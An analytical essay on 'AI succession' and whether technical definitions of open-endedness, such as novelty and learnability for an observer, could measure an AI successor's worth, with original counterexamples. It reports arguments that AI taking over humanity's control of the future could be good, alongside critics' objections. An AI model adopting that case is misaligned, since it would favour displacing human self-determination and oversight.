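# Technical definitions of open-endedness as measures of an AI successor's value

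## The successor question and what a measure would have to do

AI succession is the idea that artificial intelligence could take over from humanity the power to shape the future, and that this might be good. A successor is the AI system or civilisation that takes over. Hardly anyone defends succession by just any AI. Almost nobody would welcome, for example, a successor that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with paperclips. People who take the idea seriously therefore need a successor criterion, a condition that a successor must meet for its takeover to count as good or at least acceptable.

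One proposed criterion for a good successor is continuing expansion, meaning that it would keep opening up new things to achieve and care about, much as evolution went from bacteria to birds and human culture from flint tools to string quartets. This seems similar to open-endedness, the property of a process that keeps producing new things without settling down, which researchers in artificial life and machine learning have formally defined in several ways. If one of these definitions captured the moral idea, people could in principle test a successor for it.

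### The case for a successor

The view has had followers in the technology industry for about a decade. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that believes in a cosmic drive towards ever more intelligent systems and wants advanced AI as fast as possible. By September 2025 there was enough interest to fill an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

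The organiser was Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. In his talk, he compared the capacity for experience and moral value to a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He asked why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and produce kinds of bliss and value that people cannot imagine. The argument assumes, without saying so, that humanity matters only because it carries the flame. Someone who thinks that people matter as the particular beings they are can accept everything he says about the flame and still reject the handover.

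Some people who expect something to replace present-day humans do not have AI in mind. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides how widely Silicon Valley shares the wish for "posthumans" to displace our species. Many who have that wish reject AI successionism because they want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The successor question is hardest when the successor is not a transformed version of us and its worth has to rest on what it is and does.

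### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, includes a long series of interviews about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. The essay behind the series, *A Worthy Successor*, defines a worthy successor roughly as a posthuman intelligence so capable, and of such moral worth, that one would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. This definition describes how a person would regard a worthy successor but doesn't specify which of its properties would earn that regard.

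Faggella fills the gap with two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" in the 1970s for the way a living cell makes the parts, including its membrane, that keep it going. Faggella broadens the term to cover a system's ongoing creation and extension of itself. The broader meaning matters because a bacterium that only maintains and copies itself is autopoietic in the biologists' sense but has expanded nothing. Whether consciousness should be a further condition alongside expansion is a separate dispute.

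A third term, potentia, underlies the traits. Spinoza used the word, Latin for power, to mean a thing's own power to act and to go on existing, as against *potestas*, power held over others. The notes to The Trajectory list an essay titled *Potentia and Potestas*. Faggella uses potentia to mean something like the whole stock of powers by which life persists, from a microbe's chemical sense to eyesight, language and whatever comes after them, and thinks what matters is that this stock grows. Shapiro (2026), who once believed in succession and now argues against it, instead glosses potentia as "the spark of life" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, though only as far as Shapiro can tell. One could try to list and compare powers in Faggella's sense, which would not be possible with a spark that is either present or absent.

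Faggella does not welcome every takeover. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed him in January 2026, and Wright's *AI After Us* (2026) discusses succession scenarios to avoid. Wood and Chace, who host the podcast London Futurists, describe a three-by-three matrix of Faggella's, with one dimension for the future a person wants from intelligent systems and the other for the methods that person would use to bring it about. Someone could therefore accept a successor criterion but think it reckless to build a successor now, or ever to build one with current methods.

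### Expansion as the test

Several of Faggella's guests treat growth as central to the successor question. Weaver Weinbaum, an independent researcher, makes the clearest case. He argued in a March 2026 interview that intelligence should do more than optimise for goals fixed in advance. In Faggella's summary, it should "expand the space of possible goals and values". Weinbaum calls this open-ended intelligence. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Mimir Center for Long-Term Futures Research, talked with Faggella in August 2024. The title of the *Anders Sandberg* episode, "Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value", suggests the same picture, in which intelligence spreads into a space of possible minds and possible goods. According to Faggella's *Martin Rees* episode, the cosmologist thinks that squandering the chance of a far more diverse and potent future would be a greater tragedy than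 the loss of our species.

These versions differ slightly. Potentia grows when beings can do more, Weinbaum's space grows when there is more to want, and Rees's future improves with the variety and power of what lives in it. A chess engine that got better for a century but never wanted anything new would do fairly well on a list of powers and badly by Weinbaum's standard. The versions share the idea that a successor is worthy if it keeps enlarging what can be valued.

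Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith* episode puts forward a wiser, AI-powered civilisation as the successor, which makes wisdom the test instead. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, meaning value in themselves, and that we should preserve them from extinction. They envisage a successor only if some disaster pushed humanity to the brink, and its job would be to preserve that value and hand it down. A successor that preserved a civilisation without adding to it could meet their criterion and fail the expansion test completely.

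Critics of succession doubt that any such test could settle the matter. Samuel replies to the torch argument that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves, so asking whether a successor would be "more valuable" than humanity is incomplete without saying to whom. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, discussing *There are two moral worldviews*, objects that successionists seem to assume moral realism, the view that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, and reports never having found a convincing argument for it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues that even the optimistic visions of life after superintelligence leave little room for human self-determination, and says that people in San Francisco talk about giving up control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. This last objection would hold even if the measure were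 perfect, because a high-scoring successor could still have taken a decision that belonged to the people it displaced. Defenders can answer that the comparison should be with what would happen otherwise. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the future is likely to be far from ideal by default, so a handoff to AIs "must only beat the alternative". It also suggests a bargain in which present-day values govern the region of space around us while distant regions go to producing as much value as possible. That addresses the worry about outcomes better than the worry about who decides, though a bargain would at least involve both sides in the decision.

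### Why nobody can check the criterion as it stands

If V(t) is the set of things that can be valued at time t, the criterion requires that for every time t there is a later time t′ such that V(t′) contains everything in V(t) and something more. This formulation makes the problem with the criterion easy to see.

Because of the word "keeps", the sentence has the form "for every moment there is a later one", and no finite record can confirm or refute a sentence of that form. A civilisation that has produced a new art every decade for ten thousand years may produce its last one tomorrow. Nor does a long period without anything new prove that novelty has ended. Geologists call the stretch of Earth's history from about 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago the "boring billion" because so little seems to have happened in it, yet animals evolved later. Replacing "keeps" with a finite condition, such as a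 minimum number of enlargements per thousand years over the period observed, would make the claim checkable, but it would then describe the past, while the moral claim was about the future.

The phrase "can be valued" is a bigger problem. If it covers everything that any possible mind could ever value, no successor can enlarge the set. If it covers only what existing minds can appreciate, the set does grow, but its size depends on whose minds we count. Humans can appreciate a fugue, but a successor's favourite pleasures might mean nothing to them. The phrase also doesn't separate the good from the bad, since a sadist values cruelty and a new form of cruelty would therefore be an addition to V.

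Under the formula above, nothing may drop out, so a successor that added a thousand arts but lost music would not count as having enlarged anything. That seems too strict. But saying that the thousand gains outweigh the loss requires assigning weights, which are value judgements. Counting each item as one is also a weighting, and an odd one, because it gives another flavour of ice cream the same weight as the first song.

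### Where open-endedness comes from

The term "open-endedness" comes from artificial life, a field that took shape in the late 1980s and studies life by building things that behave like it, often in software. Its researchers wanted to reproduce the way biological evolution has kept producing new kinds of organism for more than three billion years, with no sign of stopping, but they found this surprisingly hard. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world in which small computer programs copied themselves, mutated, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray started it with a single program 80 instructions long. Parasites soon appeared, which were much shorter programs that used their neighbours' copying code, followed by hosts that resisted them and then programs that exploited the parasites. Nobody had programmed these in. But Tierra eventually stopped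 producing such novelties, and simulations like it tended to settle into variations on what they already contained. Researchers came to use "open-ended evolution" for what nature had and the simulations lacked. Machine learning later adopted the broader word, open-endedness, for AI systems that would go on generating new problems and solutions.

Technical definitions of open-endedness seem to offer much of what successionists need. Successionists and open-endedness researchers both care about a process that keeps producing. The definitions also make no mention of humans or any other species, so a test built on them would not rule out an AI in advance. Faggella objects to ruling AI out this way when he criticizes tying moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". And the definitions are exact, or aim to be. One of the most prominent sets two conditions, novelty and learnability, both defined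 by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. But the definitions concern new things, while the successor criterion concerns things worth valuing, and being new, as Tierra's parasites were, does not make something worth valuing.

### Four demands on a measure

For a definition of open-endedness to do the work of the successor criterion, it would have to meet four demands.

1. It must be exact. Two people with the same data should arrive at the same reading, which means that the definition has to specify whatever the reading depends on, including who is observing and for how long. Potentia does not meet this demand yet, as Shapiro's gloss shows.
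2. Someone must be able to read it off a real system in finite time. Exactness does not guarantee this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, a perfectly precise quantity, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can compute it for every string. A successor would add practical obstacles, since it might produce far more than any outside observer could look at.
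3. It must separate cases that we would judge differently. An endless stream of random digits is always new in a sense, and so is the output of a good mathematics department. Two civilisations might invent at the same pace, one in medicine and music and the other in methods of torment. If a measure gives the members of either pair the same reading, it has missed something that matters to the choice. It also has to allow comparison between the successor and a future that humans go on running, because on Forethought's argument that comparison is the one that decides.
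4. It must be valid, so that a higher reading means more value. In symbols, if m is the measure, then m(A) > m(B) should imply that A is the better successor. A weaker version adds "other things being equal". It is easier to defend and a good deal less useful, since an AI civilisation would differ from ours in nearly everything at once.

Validity is easy to confuse with reliability, which is only the consistency of a measure's readings. Measuring people's heads with a tape is reliable, because ten careful assistants will get the same circumference for the same head to within a few millimetres, today and next week. If somebody used that figure to rank people by wisdom, the readings would be just as consistent but almost useless for judging wisdom. A better tape would not help, because the mistake is in inferring wisdom from head size. Reliability without validity is common, and it is misleading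 because consistent numbers look like knowledge. An unreliable measure is no use either, since a figure that changed with each assistant could not track anything.

The usual way to check a measure's validity is to compare it with something else we trust. A company can check an entrance test against how well the people it hired did their jobs five years later. The value of a civilisation has no such later result to check against, so we have only our judgements about particular cases. The demand for separation therefore also serves as a test of validity. If a measure ranks the inventors of torment equal to the inventors of medicine, that is strong evidence against its validity. Agreement with our judgements is weaker evidence in its favour, because we can judge confidently only cases of roughly human scale, and a successor would lie well outside them.

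Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist who created Mathematica, raised a more radical doubt in Faggella's own series. He suggested that concepts such as goodness, suffering and moral progress may not extend beyond the present human context. If he is right, one could still count a successor's inventions exactly, but there would be no fact about their value to measure, so no measure of that value could be valid.

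## Open-endedness as novelty and learnability for an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by eight researchers at Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness in terms of novelty and learnability. The researchers wanted to make precise a remark by Lisa Soros, who works on open-ended evolution, that an open-ended system leaves us "surprised in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Novelty corresponds to the surprise, and learnability to its making sense afterwards.

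### The two conditions

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which could be organisms, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer has a statistical model that predicts any later one. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the error in the observer's prediction of artifact T from the first t, so ℓ(10, 50) is the error in predicting the fiftieth artifact from the first ten. Because a system may be partly random, the conditions for novelty and learnability use the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], the average over many identical copies of the system.

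A system shows novelty if

> for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any point, every future artifact would eventually be followed by one that the observer would find harder to predict. The harder artifact need not come next, so the system may have long stretches of artifacts that are easy to predict.

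A system is learnable if

> for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability requires that the longer the observer has watched the system, the better it predicts any fixed later artifact. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. The work is novel to a student who knows only Newton's mechanics, because Maxwell's equations would be hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones. The student probably ignores the font and pays attention to the method. The definition represents this through the loss, which counts errors only about the features the observer wants to learn about. Whether a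 loss can represent interest in any richer sense is a separate question.

They also require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, invent its own sequence, and find that novel and learnable instead.

With the observer and the loss fixed, the definition is exact, but it doesn't say which observer should count.

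### Time horizons, bits and probabilities

Both conditions cover every future moment, so no finite record can establish them, which is the same problem that the word "keeps" caused for the successor criterion. Hughes and colleagues therefore introduce a time horizon τ, a limit on how far the observer's view extends. A system is infinitely open-ended if it stays open-ended however large τ becomes, and finitely open-ended if the conditions hold up to some particular τ. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks, which an automatic curriculum ordered to suit its current ability. AdA's new skills kept surprising human observers for about a month of training. Novelty then began to level off because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was too small, so AdA counts as open-ended with a horizon of about a month.

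Read literally, the finite version of novelty would fail for every system at the last artifact before τ, because that artifact has no successor inside the horizon. One could let T′ lie beyond the horizon, but the finite claim would then again depend on something nobody has observed. One could instead exempt the final stretch, but somebody would have to decide how long it is.

The observer's memory also limits how long a system stays open-ended. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. For a long time, the reader occasionally finds an article more surprising than any before it, and what they already know helps with what comes next. Eventually their memory fills up, and having read more no longer helps. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will struggle with the article on the chain rule. A reader who sticks to a narrow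 topic, such as elliptic curve cryptography, will run out of articles.

They also give a version based on compression, which they conjecture is equivalent under suitable conditions. The observer uses the history to encode each new artifact as the shortest string of bits it can. Novelty means that some later artifact always needs a longer string, and learnability means that more history always shortens the string for any given artifact. The encoding may be lossy, as long as the error stays under a fixed threshold. To avoid depending on one threshold, they suggest using the whole curve that relates the number of bits to the allowed error, and requiring the curve to rise for later artifacts and fall with more history. They leave open exactly how to compare two curves.

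Finally, they concede that learnability as stated is strict, since every additional artifact must help. A version they call weaker and more practical requires only that the loss is unlikely to rise as the observer sees more:

> for every T and all t < t′ < T, P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ,

where δ is some small probability. They wonder whether δ should be a constant or should depend on the times involved, which turns out to matter a good deal.

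### A simpler definition

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues had proposed a simpler definition the year before, in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023). An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates something new from that observer's perspective. The observer, who may be a person or an algorithm, determines what counts as new. The definition has no loss and no learnability condition. It does imply that the process generates infinitely many distinct things, because after any n of them it will eventually generate another.

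They point out that trivial cases meet their definition. An agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 never runs out of new goals. An agent that aims for ever higher speeds approaching its physical limit also never runs out, although the later speeds are nearly identical. They suggest that observers could be more demanding about what is new, or that the process could have to keep generating new spaces of goals as well as new goals within a space. They admit that the new spaces could also be trivially different, and that nothing in their definition implies the agent gets better at anything.

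Hughes and colleagues present their own definition as a sharper version of this one. "New" now means unpredictable from a model that the observer has learned from the history, and they say this excludes continual but uninteresting variety such as white noise on a television screen. Whether the counting agent is open-ended under this definition depends on the observer. One who has worked out the rule predicts every number with zero loss, and so finds neither novelty nor learnability. But counting is open-ended for a naive observer who always guesses the last number seen, because the squared error, (T − t)², grows with T and shrinks as t grows.

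Sigaud and colleagues also suggest a practical test, which is to plot how many new goals an agent has found over its life and extrapolate. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, rather than flattening towards a constant. Somebody has to mark which goals are new, and on a short record slow logarithmic growth looks much like a curve about to flatten.

### The authors' test cases

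*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains how a learner that seeks out whatever it predicts badly will get stuck watching television static, which is always unpredictable and has no structure to learn. This is familiar to researchers who build curious machines as the noisy television problem, and a useful definition of open-endedness must not count static as open-ended.

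According to the paper by Hughes and colleagues, the noisy television is learnable but not novel. Suppose that each frame is a single random number with average 0 and variance 1, and that the observer predicts the average of the frames so far. After t frames its expected squared error is 1 + 1/t, which is 1.1 after ten frames and 1.01 after a hundred. The error keeps falling as the observer sees more frames, so the static is learnable. But for an observer that has seen a given number of frames, the expected error is the same for the next frame as for one a million frames later. Later frames are therefore no harder to predict, so the static is not novel. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), an account of a talk by Hughes, describes static as "novel but useless", which fits ordinary usage but reverses the paper's analysis.

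Suppose someone keeps switching a television to a random, unrelated channel. Hughes and colleagues say that the observer may experience novelty at each switch, but that the system isn't learnable, and so isn't open-ended, because the channels already seen carry no information about the next one. The novelty inequality requires more than a surprise at every switch, though. If the person picks each channel in the same random way, all future channels are equally hard to predict, so the television fails novelty as well.

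Other cases vary the observer of a system that designs one aircraft after another. A mouse might find the designs novel but can't learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien who already knows everything about aircraft can understand each design but won't find it new.

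"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" uses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as its leading example of a system that is open-ended within a narrow domain. The artifacts are the policies, or ways of choosing moves, that AlphaGo produced during training. Expert players found its winning moves improbable, but they learned from them and improved, and AlphaGo went on to find policies that beat the improved players. An oracle that knew the perfect strategy for Go and tracked only how often each policy won against it would never find any of them novel. For an average player, AlphaGo's play becomes novel earlier in training and eventually becomes so strange that the player can learn nothing from it.

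Even for experts, AlphaGo can be open-ended only up to a horizon, as AdA was. Go has a finite number of positions and a best possible way to play, so there must come a point after which no stronger policy exists. POET, the third main example from machine learning, evolves obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that learn to cross them. Hughes and colleagues expect it to plateau too, once its walkers can cross every terrain it can generate.

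### The 2024 verdict on foundation models

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues gave foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, as their negative example, judging that they were not open-ended for any observer able to model the training data. Developers train a model on a fixed dataset. Since the model learned the distribution of that data, an observer can learn it too, and after that, as with the television, only chance can surprise the observer. A person might still find such a model endlessly new because nobody can remember that much text, but they thought narrower tasks such as planning showed the limits of its ability to find new solutions. They noted two gaps in the argument. Developers periodically retrain models on new data, and a model's output depends on its context, so a model with an external check on validity might be able to recombine ideas without end.

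Developers have since built many systems that use the second gap. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs and automatic tests select the better ones. The system improved on a matrix-multiplication method from 1969. Air Street Press lists it alongside two others from around the same time: Sakana AI's AI Scientist, which generated workshop papers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and tests the result. The abstract of *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, an invited talk at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes combining open-endedness with foundation models as "already yielding practical results", for example in automating prompt writing and the search for a model's weaknesses.

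How much these loops changed is disputed. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that most self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on a fixed, handcrafted procedure for making improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself because its test tasks and its self-modification both consist of coding. A system that practiced writing poetry would not get this benefit. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) similarly objects that training and evaluation mostly reward competence after someone else has settled the structure of the research. Searching within a representation cannot express a variable that the representation omits.

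Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, develop this complaint into a scale with four levels. A standard chatbot is at the first level and works with concepts and standards that people supplied. AlphaEvolve is at the second because it improves its candidates repeatedly but takes its vocabulary and its test of success from outside. The third level includes systems such as DreamCoder, which turns recurring pieces of its own programs into reusable building blocks. Systems at the fourth level would invent concepts, keep the useful ones and revise their own standards for judging them. Cao and Yang saw no clear example of such a system as of July 2026. They ask whether a model that had never encountered mathematics would come up with the concept of number if it were shown five apples, seven chairs and three people.

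As Cao and Yang note, the ladder describes how a system works inside, while the 2024 definition looks only at its output. AlphaEvolve could stay one step from the bottom of the ladder and still surprise and teach mathematicians for years. So even if their placement of current systems is right, it doesn't show that those systems fail the two conditions for a human observer. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues adopt the 2024 definition in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026). They treat current systems as points on a continuum and say that fully open-ended ones are "not yet widely deployed". The old verdict no longer describes the best systems well on a finite horizon, and nobody knows whether it does on an infinite one.

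### Two systems that pass and shouldn't

Hughes and colleagues claim that their definition excludes systems that intuitively lack open-endedness. Other researchers rely on the definition. For example, *ROTATE* (2025), which presents a method for training AI agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, argues that the method meets both conditions. But the following two examples, which are original calculations and not published results, also meet both conditions.

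The first system is a random walk that moves one step up when a fair coin lands heads and one step down when it lands tails. The artifact X_T is the position after T tosses. The observer knows the rule and uses squared error as its loss. Its best prediction of any future position is the current one, and each toss in between adds 1 to the expected squared error, so E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t. After 10 tosses, the expected error is 100 for X_110 and 101 for X_111. Later positions are always harder to predict, so novelty holds. After 60 tosses, the expected error for X_110 is only 50. More history always reduces the error for a given future position, so learnability holds too, and the random walk is open-ended under the definition.

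One might reply that a random walk does at least go to new places. The other example is a quantity that always drifts back to its average. At each step it keeps about 71 per cent of its previous value and then adds +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin:

> X_T = φX_{T−1} + noise, with φ² = 0.5 and noise variance 1.

If it starts at zero, it always stays between −3.42 and 3.42. One step ahead, the observer's only error comes from the new toss, so the expected error is 1. Two steps ahead, the later toss adds 1 and the earlier one, which has shrunk by then, adds φ² = 0.5, so the expected error is 1.5. A third step adds 0.25. In general, the expected error h steps ahead is 2(1 − 0.5ʰ), which rises towards 2 but never reaches it.

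| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure static, for an observer who knows the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantity that drifts back to its average | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.998 |
| Random walk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The numbers in the middle row always increase, if only slightly, so a later artifact is always harder to predict than an earlier one. An observer who has seen more artifacts is also closer to the one being predicted, and predicts it better. Novelty and learnability therefore both hold for a quantity that fluctuates within the same narrow band forever.

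The reason is the same in both cases. Suppose the expected error depends only on how far ahead the observer is predicting, and grows with that distance. Later artifacts are then harder to predict, which gives novelty, and an observer with more history is closer to the artifact and predicts it better, which gives learnability. Most forecasting is like this. For example, the temperature at a weather station, measured against the seasonal normal, is easier to predict for tomorrow than for next week, and far enough ahead the forecast is no better than the long-run average.

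The noisy television fails to meet the definition of open-endedness only because its frames are completely independent of one another. If each frame retained a tenth of the previous frame's value, the expected errors for successive frames would be 1, 1.01, 1.0101 and so on, and the television would meet the definition.

This also weakens the 2024 argument about foundation models, because the same model can pass or fail depending on how one divides its output into artifacts. If the artifacts are independent answers to unrelated questions, an observer who has modelled the training data is like someone watching pure static. But if they are successive pages of one long story, the observer will generally predict the next page better than one fifty pages later, so the model behaves like the drifting quantity.

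By contrast, the simpler definition from 2023 correctly excludes the drifting quantity for a sensible observer. Someone who rounds it to the nearest whole number sees only the seven values from −3 to 3, and nothing new can appear after all seven have. The random walk also counts as open-ended under this definition, since it eventually reaches every whole number.

### Attempts at repair

Several researchers have criticised the definition, or novelty more generally, on similar grounds. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, write that novelty and learnability "do not fully capture open-endedness", because an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment in which a population of language-model agents write and build on texts. Some conditions yielded more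 novel texts, but the extra novelty came from noisier writing, not accumulation. The paper therefore requires novelty to come with persistence, deep lineages and rising complexity. Lineage alone would not rule out the random walk, because each position in it descends from the one before.

An older precedent comes from artificial life. In 2019 Arend Hintze argued that his simple evolutionary model met all the requirements that earlier researchers had proposed for open-ended evolution. He found the behaviour that evolved in it underwhelming, and concluded that the field needed better definitions of complexity and diversity. *The Importance of Open-Endedness* (2020) recounts this but disputes that the model met every requirement.

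A defender of the 2024 definition could, with some justification, blame the loss. Caring about the exact position of a random walk is unusual, and the definition only implies that the walk is open-ended for an observer who does. But this defense gives up much of what the definition was supposed to do. Squared error is a standard loss, chosen here without special knowledge of the system, and if excluding the random walk depends on the observer's judgment about what is worth predicting, the definition's two inequalities are not enough to exclude it.

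The same trouble arises if the observer counts bits, as in the compression version, instead of measuring squared error. Recording the exact position of the random walk takes on average 1 bit one step ahead, 1.5 bits two steps ahead and about 1.81 bits three steps ahead, and the number keeps rising. The drifting quantity scores even higher. Each sequence of tosses leads to a different exact value, so recording the value h steps ahead takes h bits, which grows without limit even though the quantity never leaves its band. An observer who tolerates an error of 0.01 needs at most nine bits to record it, however far ahead the observer looks.

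#### Demanding that novelty grow without limit

We could require that, for every t, the expected loss eventually exceeds any given bound. With squared error, this excludes the drifting quantity, whose error stays below 2, but not the random walk, whose error grows without bound.

Requiring the loss to grow without limit also means that no system, however inventive, could qualify as open-ended under a bounded loss. Some natural losses are bounded: the share of wrong predictions can't exceed one, and neither can the error in predicting a win rate, the quantity Hughes and colleagues use for the oracle watching Go. If an observer is free to switch to an unbounded loss, whether a system qualifies depends on the choice of scale.

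#### Subtracting the noise

Learning can reduce the part of a prediction error that comes from ignorance, but not the part that comes from chance. Hughes and colleagues argue that taking the expectation deals with chance in principle, and suggest subtracting an estimate of the irreducible error in practice. Taking the expectation is enough for the noisy television, where the irreducible error is constant. In the random walk, the irreducible error grows the further ahead the observer predicts, so taking the expectation doesn't remove the effect of chance.

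Subtracting the irreducible error works better. If the observer knows the rule, all of its error in either example is irreducible, so the remainder is always zero and both systems fail both conditions, as they should. But suppose the observer doesn't know that the coin is fair. It estimates the average step from the tosses so far and expects the walk to continue at that rate. Its expected error is then higher by (T − t)²/t than that of an observer who knows the coin is fair. For a prediction of position 1,000, the extra error is 8,100 after 100 tosses and 500 after 500. It grows without limit as T increases and falls as t increases. So the random walk passes again, even with the noise subtracted and unlimited growth required, because the observer keeps refining its estimate of one number, the average step.

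The subtraction also requires knowing how well the best possible predictor would do, which depends on the predictor's computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no feasible calculation can distinguish from coin tosses. If such a generator drives the walk, a predictor with unlimited computing power can predict every step, so there is no irreducible error to subtract and the walk is open-ended again.

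#### Asking for improvement nearly every time

The probabilistic version of learnability does exclude the random walk, although it was proposed as the weaker condition. Suppose the observer is predicting the walk's position 1,000 tosses ahead and then sees one more toss. That toss is as likely to move the walk away from its final position as towards it, so the loss rises with probability one half, and the condition fails for any constant δ below one half. Even if the observer sees half of the remaining tosses, its prediction gets worse about 35 per cent of the time.

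It would also fail for nearly everything else that involves chance. Reading one more paper from a laboratory can easily make a student's guess about a paper ten years away slightly worse. If δ may depend on the times involved, one can relax the requirement just enough to include the student's case again, but that would probably include the random walk again too.

#### Measuring what the observer learns

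The remaining approach measures learning instead of errors. Herrmann and Schmidhuber review three candidate measures. Information gain is how far an artifact changes the observer's beliefs. Learning progress is how much it improves the observer's score on some task. Compression progress is how much it shortens the total description of everything seen so far, including the description of the observer's own model. An observer who knows the rule of the random walk makes no progress on any of these measures by watching it.

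All three measures assess past progress, but the definition concerns the future. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask when past progress predicts future progress. For strings of data that a computer gradually learns to compress, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments with three simple kinds of computing system support this. Nobody has shown that inventions behave the same way, but if they did, a long time without a breakthrough would be evidence that a system had stopped being open-ended.

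Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer the most developed way of separating structure from noise. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data for an observer with limited computing power. They call the information in that model epiplexity, and the remaining information is noise for that observer. Photographs of animals have a good deal of epiplexity, but shuffling their pixels removes almost all of it, even though the shuffled images are harder to predict.

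Finzi and colleagues devised the measure for choosing training data, but it suggests a definition of open-endedness: a system is open-ended if the observer's best model of its output keeps growing. For the random walk, the best model is "take the last position and add or subtract one", which is as short after a million tosses as after ten. The model for the drifting quantity is hardly longer, so neither system meets the definition, and nor does the faulty television. A system with a simple rule can still meet it over any finite horizon if the rule has rich consequences. Conway's Game of Life runs on a few rules for switching cells on and off in a grid, but a limited observer who can't simulate it exactly has plenty to learn about the patterns that move and collide in it.

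This is the best repair of the four, but it too has drawbacks. Whether a system counts as open-ended now depends on the observer's computing power as well as its knowledge and its loss, so a stream that looks like noise to one observer may contain a lot of structure for another. Researchers can only estimate epiplexity, for example from how quickly a neural network's loss falls as it trains on the data, and that estimate depends on the network they use. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to any given task. A system could therefore keep teaching its observer new structure forever without helping the observer do anything.

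## Counting only information that improves performance

Zhu and Van Roy address the problem of novelty without improvement by counting only the information an agent needs to earn more reward.

In machine-learning contests, a high novelty score on its own is weak evidence that a solution is good. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, ran AI agents on ten past contests from Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate predictive model. A language model compared the agents' solutions with the most similar public human ones and rated their novelty from 0 to 4. Agents running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 1.42, against 0.74 for gold-medal human solutions, yet only 21 per cent of their runs reached medal standard. Solutions that agents had written for a different contest scored highest, at 2.39. Among the human medallists, however, novelty rose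 from bronze to silver to gold.

### Bandit problems

Zhu and Van Roy work with bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines whose average payoffs are unknown, and in each round pulls one lever and sees what it pays. Sticking with the machine that has paid best so far earns money now, but trying another might reveal a better one. In the mathematical version, an agent is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far, A is the action it chooses, and θ stands for all the unknown facts that determine the payoffs.

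The definition also uses mutual information, written I(θ; A), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the gambler picks a machine blindly, seeing the choice gives no information about the machines, so the mutual information is zero. If there are eight machines, each equally likely to be the best, and the gambler always picks the best one, anyone who sees the choice learns which machine is best. The mutual information is then log 8, about 2.08. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits, and 2.08 nats equal the three bits needed to identify one of eight machines.

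### The bit-equivalent

The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

> B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected payoff is at least ρ.

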